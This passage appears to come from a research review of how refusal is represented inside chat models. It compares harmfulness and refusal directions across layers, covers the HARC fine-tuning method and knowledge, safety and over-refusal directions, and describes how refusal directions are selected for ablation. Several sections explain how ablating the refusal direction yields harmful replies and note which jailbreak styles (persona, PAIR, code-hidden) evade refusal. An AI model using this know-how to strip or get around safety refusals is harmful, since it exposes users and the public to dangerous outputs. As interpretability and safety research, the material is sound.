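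The clustering followed harmfulness at the last token of the request and behaviour at the last template token. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison at neighbouring tokens, and the last token of the request was the only one where both unusual groups fell on the side matching their harmfulness in every model tested.

The paper acknowledges another possible explanation for the result at the template token. A model might refuse a harmless request because it misjudges the request as harmful, so requests that cluster by behaviour could still be clustering by judged harmfulness. The result at the earlier token counts against this, since the same requests lie on the harmless side there, but the model's judgement could in principle change between the two tokens.

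The harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the request, and the refusal direction comes from the last template token. In Llama 2, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees. They are still related, because in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, that cosine is about six standard deviations above the average for random directions.

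### Changing the judgement or only the reply

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations on harmless requests makes Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse them, so refusal rates alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues distinguished their effects with what they call a reply inversion task. They appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so an answer that sounds like a refusal means that the request is harmless.

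| Request | Usual answer | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Making a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

When the model is asked whether making a bomb could cause harm, adding the refusal direction changes its answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction carried a judgement of harm, adding it should leave "Certainly" in place or strengthen it. It seems much more likely that the direction favours words of refusal whatever the question is.

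The test gives better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction moves the answer towards "Certainly", away from the wording of a refusal, so it can't just be a refusal direction. The refusal direction might still carry some judgement of harm, because a strong push towards "No" could hide a weaker push towards "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues say only that steering along the refusal direction may not always reverse the model's judgement.

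Fine-tuning gives further evidence that the harmfulness and refusal signals can separate. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal stayed largely unchanged. There may not be a single harmfulness direction, though. *harmfulness directions in olmo* found that subcategories of harm in Olmo 3 7B share a structured space without converging on one direction.

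### The profile across layers in Llama-3.1-8B

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed the harmfulness and refusal directions through every layer. They used the results to build a fine-tuning method, Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC). They took both directions from the same split of 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and changed only the token, using the last token of the request for harmfulness and a post-instruction token for refusal.

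In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions peaks near layer 12 and drops through layers 20 to 28. Chua and colleagues describe the directions as tightly coupled in the middle layers and most decoupled in the late layers.

They then took two more directions from the model's replies, averaging activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply. Besides ordinary answers to harmless requests and ordinary refusals, they needed harmful replies, which they obtained by ablating the refusal direction during generation. With $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ for the average over each kind of reply, the response directions before rescaling to unit length are

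$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{benign}}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}}$$

This comes closer to separating harmfulness from refusal, because the second direction comes from comparing refusal with compliance on harmful requests only. But that direction also picks up every other difference between a short apology and a page of instructions.

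Chua and colleagues report that the two harmfulness directions and the two refusal directions form "a single entangled subspace" at layer 12. By layer 27, the directions within each pair are still aligned, but the harmfulness directions are nearly perpendicular to the refusal directions.

This description is too strong for the response directions. Their cosine in Llama falls from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27, or from an angle of about 63 degrees to one of about 74. The directions move apart, but they were never close to sharing one axis. Zero is also the wrong baseline for this pair, because the average for harmful replies appears in both formulas with opposite signs. If the three averages were equally far from one another, the cosine would be −0.5, so 0.27 still indicates a substantial relation at layer 27. The two prompt directions come from different tokens and don't share an average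 in this way, so the evidence for their separation doesn't have this problem.

The harmfulness and refusal signals separate at layer 27 on some jailbreak prompts. Among successful attacks, prompts that give the model a persona score high on the harmfulness direction and low on the refusal direction. Requests hidden in code score low on both, much like harmless prompts. Prompts from PAIR, a method that rewords a request repeatedly, score low on harmfulness but high on refusal. The model still answers them, so a high score on the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal, at least at layer 27.

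The harmfulness signal often returns once the model starts replying. For the persona and PAIR attacks, the reply activations cluster with those from ordinary harmful replies, even though the PAIR prompts had scored low on harmfulness. A direction measured on the prompt can therefore miss a harmfulness signal that appears only during the reply.

### Scoring layers and training them

Chua and colleagues wanted to train the layers where the two concepts are most distinct, so they gave each layer a score:

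$$\text{score}(l) = \sigma_p \cdot \sigma_r \cdot c_h \cdot c_r$$

Here $\sigma_p$ is 1 minus the absolute cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions on the prompt, and $\sigma_r$ is the same quantity for the response. The factor $c_h$ is the absolute cosine between the prompt and response harmfulness directions, and $c_r$ is the same quantity for refusal. Because the score is the product of these four factors, a layer scores well only if all of them are fairly large. This happens when harmfulness and refusal differ from each other but each looks similar in the prompt and the response. The method excludes a few layers at either end of the network.

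The score selects layers 25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 21 to 24 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Chua and colleagues plotted the score against relative depth and found that the curves for the 8B and 70B Llama models overlapped. At least in the Llama family, the late separation therefore seems to depend on the fraction of the network a prompt has passed through.

The score ranks layers within a model, so even the highest-scoring layer may separate harmfulness and refusal poorly. At layer 27 in Qwen, for example, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is about 0.1 in the prompt and 0.69 in the response. The agreement between prompt and response is 0.31 for harmfulness and 0.30 for refusal. The score is therefore 0.9 × 0.31 × 0.31 × 0.30, or 0.026, compared with about 0.010 at layer 12. Layer 27 scores higher because prompt and response agree better there, although harmfulness and refusal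 are less distinct in the response.

HARC then trains the model so that harmful prompts activate both directions at the chosen layers and harmless prompts activate neither. Although the loss never compares the two directions, the cosine similarity between them rises sharply after training in layers 25 to 28 of Llama, peaking at layer 27. It stays high in layers 29 to 31, which the loss didn't target, and hardly changes in earlier layers. Qwen shows the same pattern around its own trained layers.

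The effect on later layers is expected, because the residual stream carries the change forward. Chua and colleagues attribute the lack of change in earlier layers to gradients not flowing backwards to positions that the loss never penalised. This explanation is doubtful. Activations at layer 25 depend on the weights of every earlier layer, so a loss at layer 25 normally sends gradients to those weights. More likely, the loss did not require the directions to align earlier, and changes close to the trained layers were enough to reduce it.

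Training also made the model harder to attack, but only part of the gain comes from coupling the directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of Llama's replies to three kinds of attack was 0.49 before training. Ordinary training on refusals, with a penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless prompts, cut it to 0.23. The full method, which includes the coupling loss, cut it to 0.12. This is some evidence that the geometry affects behaviour, although the coupling loss also changes the activations in other ways.

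### A model in which the directions stay apart

Kompella and Mahajan (2026, *Decided Upstream, Written Late*) found that the harmfulness and refusal signals do not merge at any depth in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers. Most of its 19 layers are mixture-of-experts layers, which replace the single MLP with 128 small networks (experts) and send each token through only a few of them.

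Their harmfulness direction is the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts, measured at the input. For the refusal direction, they compared the model's refusals with its compliant responses, measured at the verdict in its output. The cosine between the two directions was at most 0.10 at every layer. In individual languages it reached 0.15 at layer 11, where the directions were still nearly perpendicular.

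The length of the refusal-related difference grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model adds its refusal signal in late layers, in a different direction from the one in which it detects harm. However, these lengths aren't normalised, and the activations at layer 18 are unusually long, which may account for part of the increase after layer 11.

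They also tested whether the harm signal leads to refusal within a single pass through the network. After adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10, they used the logit lens to measure how likely refusal words were at later layers. They say the boost fades within about two layers, but the decline appears slower in their numbers. The log-probability of refusal words rose by 1.70 at layer 10 and was still 1.62 higher at layer 12. The boost fell to 0.62 at layer 14, and by layer 18 the log-probability was 1.31 lower than without the addition.

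The effect on the predicted words fades in this test, but the added vector itself may persist, since the test doesn't track it. The logit lens is also less reliable in the middle of a network.

When Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction again for every token the model generated, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. So the harmfulness direction has a strong effect on refusal even though it is almost perpendicular to the refusal-related difference.

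These two findings are compatible because a later layer can read a signal along one direction and write its output along another. A cosine near zero means that two directions barely overlap, but one signal may still cause the other.

Adding the refusal-related difference, by contrast, produced a refusal in at most one of five trials. Five trials is very few, but if the result holds, this vector separates refused from answered cases without controlling whether the model refuses, so it isn't a refusal direction in the full sense. It may be a consequence of refusing, such as the model's preparation to write an apology.

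### Early attention and late MLPs

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of each layer make harmfulness detectable and which parts produce the refusal. They compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. They measured how well a classifier can separate prompts and which words the activations favour, so their results don't include angles between directions.

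For harmfulness, they trained linear classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts, using the residual stream just before and just after each attention block and MLP added its output. Attention improved the separation, mostly in early layers, while MLPs barely changed it. A classifier could still detect harmfulness in the MLPs' outputs, but that information was apparently already in the stream.

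For refusal, they used the logit lens to compare the scores of refusal words with those of compliance words. With $z_w$ for the score of word $w$, the refusal evidence in an activation $\mathbf{h}$ is

$$\text{RES}(\mathbf{h}) = \log \sum_{w \in \text{refusal}} e^{z_w} \;-\; \log \sum_{w \in \text{compliance}} e^{z_w}$$

If the refusal words have a total probability of 0.6 and the compliance words 0.2, the refusal evidence is log 3, or about 1.1. If an MLP's output changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1, the evidence rises to log 8, or about 2.1, so the MLP has added about 1.0. Weng and colleagues computed this change for harmful and harmless prompts and took the difference between the averages, which removes any general tendency to favour refusal words.

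MLPs wrote more refusal evidence than attention did in all 18 instruction-tuned models, and the largest contributions came near the end of the network. The share of positive MLP contributions from the last quarter of the layers rose from a median of 23% before instruction tuning to 64% after it. Classifiers detected harmfulness no better after tuning than before, so the models already had this information.

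The refusal direction may contain a harmfulness part that models learn before safety training, which could also explain why Arditi and colleagues found traces of the direction in base models.

The late concentration should be interpreted with some caution because the logit lens can miss refusal evidence in early layers. This limitation applies to both base and tuned models, so it can't easily explain the whole rise from 23% to 64%. But the two measurements used different positions because only the tuned models had a chat template. When Weng and colleagues gave the base and tuned models in six pairs the same input, MLPs still wrote more refusal evidence after tuning, but its distribution across layers varied between models.

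In one experiment, changing the output of earlier attention shifted the final evidence for refusal. Resetting the later MLPs to their original outputs removed much of this shift, while resetting later attention removed substantially less. This supports the idea that attention gathers signs of harm and later MLPs turn them into a refusal.

In six Qwen models that can write out their reasoning, harmfulness stayed detectable throughout that reasoning, but MLPs added little refusal evidence until just before the answer. Measurements at the input and at the verdict, like those on Sarvam-30B, may therefore capture two different stages of one process.

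### Recognition and execution

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, call the two signals recognition and execution, and report a layer profile that differs from both of the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the signals is around −0.9 in early layers and approaches the level of random vectors in deep layers. They interpret this as an early reflex in which the two signals are linked, followed by a separation that leaves the model able to recognise harm without refusing.

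They built their directions from a different comparison. They ran each model normally and again with a set of attention heads important for refusal switched off. Write $\mathbf{D}$ for the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the normal run, and $\mathbf{D}'$ for the same difference with the heads off. Wu and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find both axes, but by their own account these approximate simple differences:

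$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{recognition}} \propto \mathbf{D}', \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{execution}} \propto \mathbf{D} - \mathbf{D}'$$

The execution vector includes the recognition vector with a minus sign, which can by itself make their cosine negative. If the heads only shortened the difference, so that $\mathbf{D} = 0.8\,\mathbf{D}'$, the execution vector would be $-0.2\,\mathbf{D}'$ and the cosine would be exactly −1. The value of −0.9 may therefore be weak evidence that recognising harm and refusing oppose each other in early layers. The cosine's later approach to zero is more informative, because it means that the heads' contribution no longer lies along the recognition axis.

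Nguyen and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues for the idea that recognition and execution happen in different layers. They define recognition layers as those where the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is largest relative to the residual stream, and execution layers as those where patching has the largest effect. They use the terms more loosely than Wu and colleagues, who measured two axes at every layer, because a large difference between harmful and harmless prompts can include both harmfulness and refusal.

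The recognition and execution layers don't separate in every model, so the gap is worth checking for in each one. After training with written explanations, the two sets of layers were distinct in Gemma-2-9B but coincided in Qwen3-8B.

### Is the disagreement about mid-depth merging real?

The studies give three different profiles, but they also mean different things by the two directions.

| Study | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction | Cosine across layers |
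|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful minus harmless, last token of request | Harmful minus harmless, template token | Peak near layer 12, low in layers 20 to 28 |
| Chua and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | Same | Same | 0.05 to 0.17 in most layers |
| Kompella and Mahajan, Sarvam-30B | Harmful minus harmless, input | Refused minus complied, verdict | At most 0.10 at every layer |
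| Wu and colleagues, three models | Harmful minus harmless, refusal heads off | What those heads add to that difference | About −0.9 early, near chance late |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Chua and colleagues used the same prompts and kinds of token for Llama and Qwen, but only Llama's cosine peaks strongly at mid-depth. Qwen's rises slightly in layers 13 to 19 and more sharply at layer 28. Their comparison of five model families is harder to interpret because it lists Qwen among the models whose prompt directions are more entangled, which doesn't fit the low cosines in Qwen's layer profile. Still, the two profiles show that merging near layer 12 isn't a general feature of chat models.

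The results also depend on the method. Wu and colleagues' study and Chua and colleagues' study both include Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, yet the profiles differ even in sign. The same two signals can't be aligned, unrelated and opposed at the same depth in a model, so the studies must be measuring different quantities under similar names.

The Sarvam-30B and Llama-3.1-8B results come from different models, contrasts and tokens, so the lack of merging in Sarvam doesn't contradict the peak in Llama. To find out whether the two models really differ, one would need to compare refused with complied cases at Llama's layer 12, or harmful with harmless prompts at a template token in Sarvam.

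The closest existing match to Sarvam's pair of directions is HARC's pair for harmfulness in the prompt and refusal versus compliance in the reply. Chua and colleagues include this pair in the entangled group at layer 12 but find the two directions nearly perpendicular at layer 27. This suggests that Llama has some overlap at mid-depth that Sarvam lacks, even with a similar contrast. The match is only rough, though, because one study averaged over 32 tokens of the reply and the other measured a verdict after written reasoning.

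The peak in Llama could also have a simpler explanation. The two prompt directions in HARC compare the same harmful and harmless prompts, so they could be similar at layer 12 only because attention has copied the harmfulness signal to the template token. The "refusal direction" at layer 12 would then mostly contain harmfulness, and the two directions would separate later as the refusal part grows at the template token. This would fit the clustering that Zhao and colleagues found and the late MLP writing that Weng and colleagues measured. The explanation would be incomplete if the refusal direction at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B also changes replies without changing judgements, but the inversion task doesn't settle whether it does.

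Researchers could use the four groups of prompts in Zhao and colleagues' study to test whether the two signals merge. They could estimate the harmfulness part by comparing harmful and harmless requests that the model answers, and the refusal part by comparing harmful requests that it refuses with harmful requests that it answers. They could then compare the two parts at each layer, using the same token for both. If the signals merge in the middle of Llama, the cosine between the parts should peak near layer 12. If only the mixture changes, the parts should stay distinct at every layer while their relative lengths change with depth.

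## Whether different kinds of refusal share a direction at each depth

Chat models refuse requests for several reasons, and any of these refusals can begin with "I'm sorry". In a safety refusal, the model declines because answering could cause harm. It can also decline because it lacks knowledge or ability, for example when a user asks about an invented person, leaves out essential details or asks a text-only model to draw. In an over-refusal, the model mistakenly declines a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one.

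The similar wording suggests that earlier layers recognise the different problems separately and later layers turn all of them into a refusal in the same way. If the later layers do this along a single direction, the directions for different kinds of refusal should grow more alike with depth and be most alike near the end of the network. Changing the activations along that shared direction should also affect every kind of refusal.

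### Knowledge and safety refusals in matched prompts

Questions that a model can't answer usually differ in topic and style from requests that it refuses for safety reasons, so a comparison based on existing datasets would mix these differences with the reason for refusing. To avoid this, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, created prompts in sets of four. Each set has a knowledge-refusal prompt, a safety-refusal prompt and an answerable control for each.

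In one example, the knowledge prompt asks for the phone number of a character in an invented novel, and its control asks for the number of the Library of Congress. The safety prompt asks for the number of a named neighbour, and its control asks for the number of the building's management office.

The team kept 213 sets in which all six of its models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. Three of the models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The other three were versions the team had trained further, first to refuse questions beyond their knowledge and then to refuse unsafe requests, so that both kinds of refusal had a known and similar origin.

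Son and colleagues took the activation at the last token of each refusal prompt, subtracted the activation for its control, and averaged the differences. This gave one knowledge direction and one safety direction per layer. The cosine between the two directions rose through the early layers, peaked between a quarter and half of the way through the network, and stayed high afterwards. The peak was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models. In two newer models, it was 0.78 (Qwen3.5-9B) and 0.72 (Gemma-3-12B).

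The peak comes too early to be explained by the directions simply merging in late layers. It falls in roughly the same part of the network as the layer 12 peak that Chua and colleagues found between harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B.

Shared wording could also make the two kinds of refusal look alike. To check this, Son and colleagues compared the activations before any subtraction. At every layer of all six models, the two refusal prompts were less similar than the two controls. In the original Llama model, the cosine similarities were 0.90 for the refusals and 0.94 for the controls. They concluded that shared templates don't explain the similarity between the refusals.

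That conclusion doesn't follow, because the controls use the same templates. Templates alone would make the controls at least as similar as the refusals, which is what the team found. The subtraction is a better safeguard against template effects because a prompt and its control have nearly the same wording, so most of the template's contribution cancels.

But the subtraction keeps anything else the two edits have in common. In the phone number example, both edits replace an individual with an institution. The instructions for writing the controls favour public institutions and official contacts for both kinds of prompt, so the shared direction may partly reflect this change of target.

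### The shared and type-specific parts

Son and colleagues then split each direction, scaled to length 1, into a shared part along the line halfway between the two directions and a type-specific part at right angles to that line. At the peak layer, the shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the type-specific part had a length of 0.32 to 0.39.

These figures restate the cosine. For two unit vectors with cosine $c$, the lengths are always

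$$\text{shared} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{type-specific} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

Two unit-length directions with a cosine of 0.794 each have a shared part of length 0.95 and a differing part of length 0.32. Two perpendicular directions would each have a "shared" part of 0.71, so 0.92 indicates less similarity than it seems to. The shared part makes up 85% to 90% of each direction's squared length, compared with 50% for perpendicular directions.

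The team also tested whether a linear classifier trained on one kind of refusal works on the other. At the peak layer, classifiers trained to tell safety prompts from their controls were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge prompts. Classifiers trained on knowledge prompts were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Safety prompts were harder to classify even for classifiers trained on them, which reached only 82% to 86%, but this explains only some of the gap, not most of it. The gap appeared in early layers and stayed about the same through the network. If the two kinds of refusal merged in late layers, it should have narrowed there.

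Son and colleagues describe refusal as a "commit-then-specify" process, in which the model first commits to refusing and later determines the reason. Their main evidence for the second step comes from measuring how far the knowledge and safety differences at each layer pointed along the knowledge-specific part at the final layer. Both values stayed near zero for most of the network, but in the last layers the knowledge value became positive and the safety value became negative.

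The opposite signs at the final layer come from the method, because the two type-specific parts are exact opposites. The timing is also uncertain, because earlier layers could hold the same information in a direction that later turned, and a final-layer reference would miss it. The late separation persisted when the team took the reference from other layers, but they measured the differences without normalizing their lengths. If the differences grow with depth, as the refusal difference in Llama-3.1-8B does, even a type-specific part that stays a constant proportion of the difference will seem to appear late. At the peak layer, that part already has a length of at least 0.32.

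There is better evidence that the type-specific part affects the reason the model gives. In the further-trained Llama, the shared direction at the final layer favours words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions favours "presently" on the knowledge side and "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side. When the team added a type-specific part to a model's activations, the wording of its refusals shifted towards lack of information or safety, depending on which part they added.

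### A much lower estimate in another model

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found far less overlap in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. They compared refusals for missing knowledge, refusals on safety grounds and requests to clarify an ambiguous question. For each, they built 64 pairs of prompts that share a template and differ in one or two phrases.

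The most effective directions for missing knowledge and safety had a cosine similarity of 0.19. The similarity was 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. All three values are above chance but far below the 0.70 to 0.79 that Son and colleagues report.

The effective directions came from slightly different layers (17, 19 and 20), which may lower the cosines a little, but the prompts probably matter more. A safety pair in this study might contrast picking a lock with drafting a meal plan, and a knowledge pair might contrast an invented novel with a real one. These edits have little in common except their effect on refusal. Each direction therefore includes more unrelated content, which lowers the cosine, while the similar edits in the sets of four probably raise it. The amount of refusal signal the two kinds share is probably between the two estimates,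 though the models also differ.

The refusal directions in Qwen3-4B don't all converge with depth either. Itai and colleagues compared directions at the same layer and found that, with depth, the ambiguity direction moved closer to the missing-knowledge direction but further from the safety direction. The cosine between the missing-knowledge and safety directions stayed at about zero or above throughout.

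Although these overlaps are small, changing one direction can affect other behaviours. When asked about a fictional character in a film, the model at first said it couldn't recall the character. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction at layer 19, it named an invented actress in the role. In the middle layers, changing the safety direction affected all three behaviours, whereas changing the ambiguity direction affected answers about unknown things but not safety refusals. A single late pathway for all three behaviours would not by itself predict this asymmetry.

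### Over-refusal and the general refusal direction

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied mistaken refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model ordinary tasks with alarming content, such as judging the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?". At each layer, they computed a direction for mistaken refusals by taking the average activation on benign tasks the model refused and subtracting the average on benign tasks it performed. They computed the general refusal direction the same way, but used refused harmful prompts in place of the refused benign tasks.

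The cosine similarity between the two refusal directions levelled off at about 0.41 around layer 17 of 32. Maskey and colleagues interpret this as partial overlap. If both kinds of refusal merged into one late direction, the cosine should have kept rising towards 1.

But a cosine of 0.41 isn't clear evidence of overlap. Both directions are computed by subtracting the same average, so zero is the wrong baseline, as it was for the response directions of Chua and colleagues. If the three averages were equally far from each other, the cosine would be 0.5. The directions of Son and colleagues don't have this problem, because each kind of refusal has its own controls.

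The over-refusal direction also contains differences between tasks. All 48 over-refusals in the original dataset came from translation and sentiment analysis, while more than half of the answered prompts came from other tasks. The paper reports that activations in the middle layers cluster mainly by task. The separation between tasks peaked at layer 12, and the over-refused prompts lay inside their tasks' clusters, close to prompts the model answered.

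A larger dataset contained twelve tasks and 233 over-refusals, about two thirds of them from one task, keyword identification. With this dataset, the cosine was 0.67 in Llama-3.1-8B, up from 0.41, and 0.90 in Gemma-3-4B. The value at which the curve levels off therefore depends heavily on the prompts and shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of the model.

Ablation provides more direct evidence of a common component. When Maskey and colleagues removed the general refusal direction, over-refusals fell from 55% to 25% and harmful refusals from 65% to 20%. They emphasise that harmful refusals fell further. The results come from single runs, though, and the relative reductions, 55% and 69%, aren't very far apart. Many over-refusals evidently depend on the general direction, even if they also depend on something particular to the task. (Over-refusals also vary along more dimensions than harmful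 refusals do.)

### Eleven categories at one layer

Joad and colleagues compared more kinds of refusal, but at only one layer. They computed a direction for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests and questions that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, they measured these directions at the second-to-last token of the prompt, in layer 20 of 42.

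Most cosines between categories were between 0.4 and 0.6, with some much higher or lower.

| Pair of categories | Cosine at layer 20 |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Unanswerable and unsupported requests | 0.80 |
| Safety (CoCoNot prompts) and unsupported requests | 0.69 |
| Safety (WildGuardMix prompts) and unsupported requests | 0.30 |
| Safety (WildGuardMix prompts) and incomplete requests | 0.13 |

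The directions formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for unclear or impossible requests. The source of the prompts matters. In the two safety rows for unsupported requests, the cosine is much higher when both categories come from the same dataset, CoCoNot. Nearly all the categories also share a pool of benign prompts, so the 0.5 baseline applies here too, and a typical cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 is little evidence of a common refusal signal.

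Measurement noise can't explain the low values. Joad and colleagues repeatedly drew 32 refused and 32 benign prompts from a category's pool and recomputed the direction. The average agreement within a category was always above 0.95. The hate speech pool has only 50 prompts, so any two draws of 32 share at least 14, which raises the agreement. But categories with hundreds of prompts were just as consistent.

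Over-refusal directions are less stable. One of the eleven categories is called over-refusal, but the paper's description of its data suggests that its direction comes from comparing unsafe prompts with benign ones, which would make it another safety direction. A separate experiment isolates mistaken refusals by comparing benign prompts that the model refused with benign prompts that it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the harmful refusal direction. Over-refusal directions from two prompt sources also had a cosine of only about 0.15 with each other. This fits Maskey and colleagues' finding that over-refusal varies with the task.

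Despite these differences in geometry, the eleven directions had similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them to the activations. At the strength used in their main comparison, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of benign ones. This result alone is weak evidence of similarity, since any vector strong enough to make the model refuse almost everything would produce it.

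The results at lower strengths are more informative. At strength 30, the direction for help with crimes made the model refuse 98% of harmful and 66% of benign requests. The direction for questions that treat the model as human needed twice the strength to reach nearly the same rates, 100% and 66%. So directions can require different strengths and still offer nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Other models had exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which left both rates at about 50%, the level before steering.

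These cosines come only from layer 20 and the second-to-last token, so they can't show whether the directions for different categories converge in later layers. Two directions with a cosine of 0.13 at layer 20 could be nearly parallel by layer 35, or they could still be far apart at the last layer.

### Evidence from the later layers

In the steering experiments, the layers after layer 20 turned several quite different vectors into refusals. They could do this without the vectors merging, because a later component can respond to several directions.

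A common pathway would have to preserve the reason for refusing, or something else would have to preserve it alongside the pathway. When Joad and colleagues added the direction for unsupported requests, all of Gemma's classified refusals cited the model's own limitations, even though the requests were harmful. Most safety directions produced refusals about harm or ethics. The pattern was less clear in Llama-3-8B, where adding the direction for unsupported requests most often produced claims not to understand (40% of cases).

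Ablating one direction from WildGuardMix safety prompts at every layer of Gemma reversed 96% of refusals in the safety and policy group but only 25% in the group of unclear or impossible requests. If all refusals required that direction, ablating it should have reversed a similar share in both groups. Some refusals in the second group must therefore use another mechanism, or be able to switch to one.

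Joad and colleagues used a different method to examine several depths: sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. At layers 9, 20 and 31, they listed the 1,000 features most strongly associated with refused prompts in each category. Any two categories shared between 787 and 973 features at layer 9, between 767 and 977 at layer 20, and between 731 and 964 at layer 31. The lowest overlap falls with depth, whereas it would be expected to rise if the different kinds of refusal merged in late layers.

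These counts aren't a very reliable measure of shared refusal. A list of 1,000 may include many features that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, which could inflate the overlap. The paper also reports that at least 878 features appear in all eleven lists at each layer, which is impossible if some pairs share fewer than 800.

The best support for a shared refusal mechanism in the late layers comes from individual attention heads. Son and colleagues looked for the heads that contribute most to the direction shared by knowledge and safety refusals. In their further-trained Llama and Qwen models, these heads were concentrated in the last fifth of the network. Switching off the top five weakened the shared signal more than switching off random heads did. In Gemma, however, the corresponding heads lay between 12% and 60% of the way through the network.

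This result is compatible with the mid-depth peak in the same study, because late heads can strengthen a direction that formed much earlier. In these models, the two kinds of refusal seem to share a component from the middle layers onward, and late layers in Llama and Qwen then seem to reinforce it. The evidence on over-refusals and unclear requests depends too much on the choice of prompts to show whether the same is true of them.

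## How researchers choose the extraction layer and token position

Llama-3 8B has 160 candidate refusal directions, but most studies keep one per model. The choice can matter a lot. In the forum study of seven small models, ablating Llama-3.1-8B's layer 9 direction produced more than twice as much compliance as ablating its layer 10 direction.

### What "best layer" can mean

The best layer could be the one where activations on harmful and harmless prompts are easiest to tell apart. This is easy to check because it doesn't require intervening on the model or reading its replies, but the choice of layer depends on how separation is measured. Suppose the average activation is (100, 10) on harmful prompts and (100, 0) on harmless ones. The cosine similarity between the averages is 0.995, so by this measure the groups look almost identical. But if the standard deviation within each group is only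 about 1 along the second axis, the averages are ten standard deviations apart, and a classifier would hardly ever confuse the groups.

Researchers can choose the layer where an activation's projection onto the refusal direction best predicts whether the model will refuse. To test whether the direction also causes refusals, they ablate or add each layer's direction and choose the layer where doing so changes refusal most.

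Researchers may also prefer the direction whose ablation has the smallest side effects on harmless prompts. This can't be the only criterion, because ablating a random direction usually has almost no effect on either harmless prompts or refusal.

These standards can favour different layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two groups are furthest apart at layer 15, but ablation works best with the direction from layer 9. Two causal measurements can also give different results. Nguyen and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-9B, patching had its largest effects in layers where adding a refusal vector had comparatively little effect.

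### The 2024 selection rule

Arditi and colleagues test the candidate direction from every layer and post-instruction token position on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts. They choose a direction by how strongly intervening with it affects refusal, and they reject candidates whose side effects are too large.

Reading full replies for hundreds of candidates would be slow, so they estimate refusal from the first token of the reply. Refusals in a given model family tend to open with one or two particular tokens, such as "I" in Llama-3 and Gemma, or "I" and "As" in Qwen. If these tokens have a total probability of $P$, the refusal score is the log-odds

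$$s = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, a score of 2.2 means 90%, and a score of −4.6 means 1%.

The rule picks the candidate whose ablation gives the lowest average score on harmful prompts, provided that it meets three conditions:

- Adding the candidate raises the average score on harmless prompts above 0.
- Ablating it changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts very little (a KL divergence below 0.1).
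- It comes from the first 80% of the layers.

Ranking directions by how much ablating them reduces refusals favours those that refusals depend on. Used alone, this ranking would also favour directions whose removal breaks the model, because gibberish rarely starts with "I cannot".

The addition condition removes candidates that aren't sufficient to cause refusal. For example, ablating a direction that represents a request's topic might disrupt refusals because it removes information about what the user wanted, but adding that direction to a request for a recipe wouldn't cause a refusal.

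The KL condition limits side effects. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the model normally gives token $w$ the probability $p_w$, and gives it $q_w$ under ablation, the divergence is

$$\text{KL} = \sum_w p_w \log\frac{p_w}{q_w}$$

Identical distributions have a divergence of 0. If a model had only two possible first tokens and ablation lowered the probability of the more likely one from 90% to 72%, the divergence would be 0.098, just under the limit.

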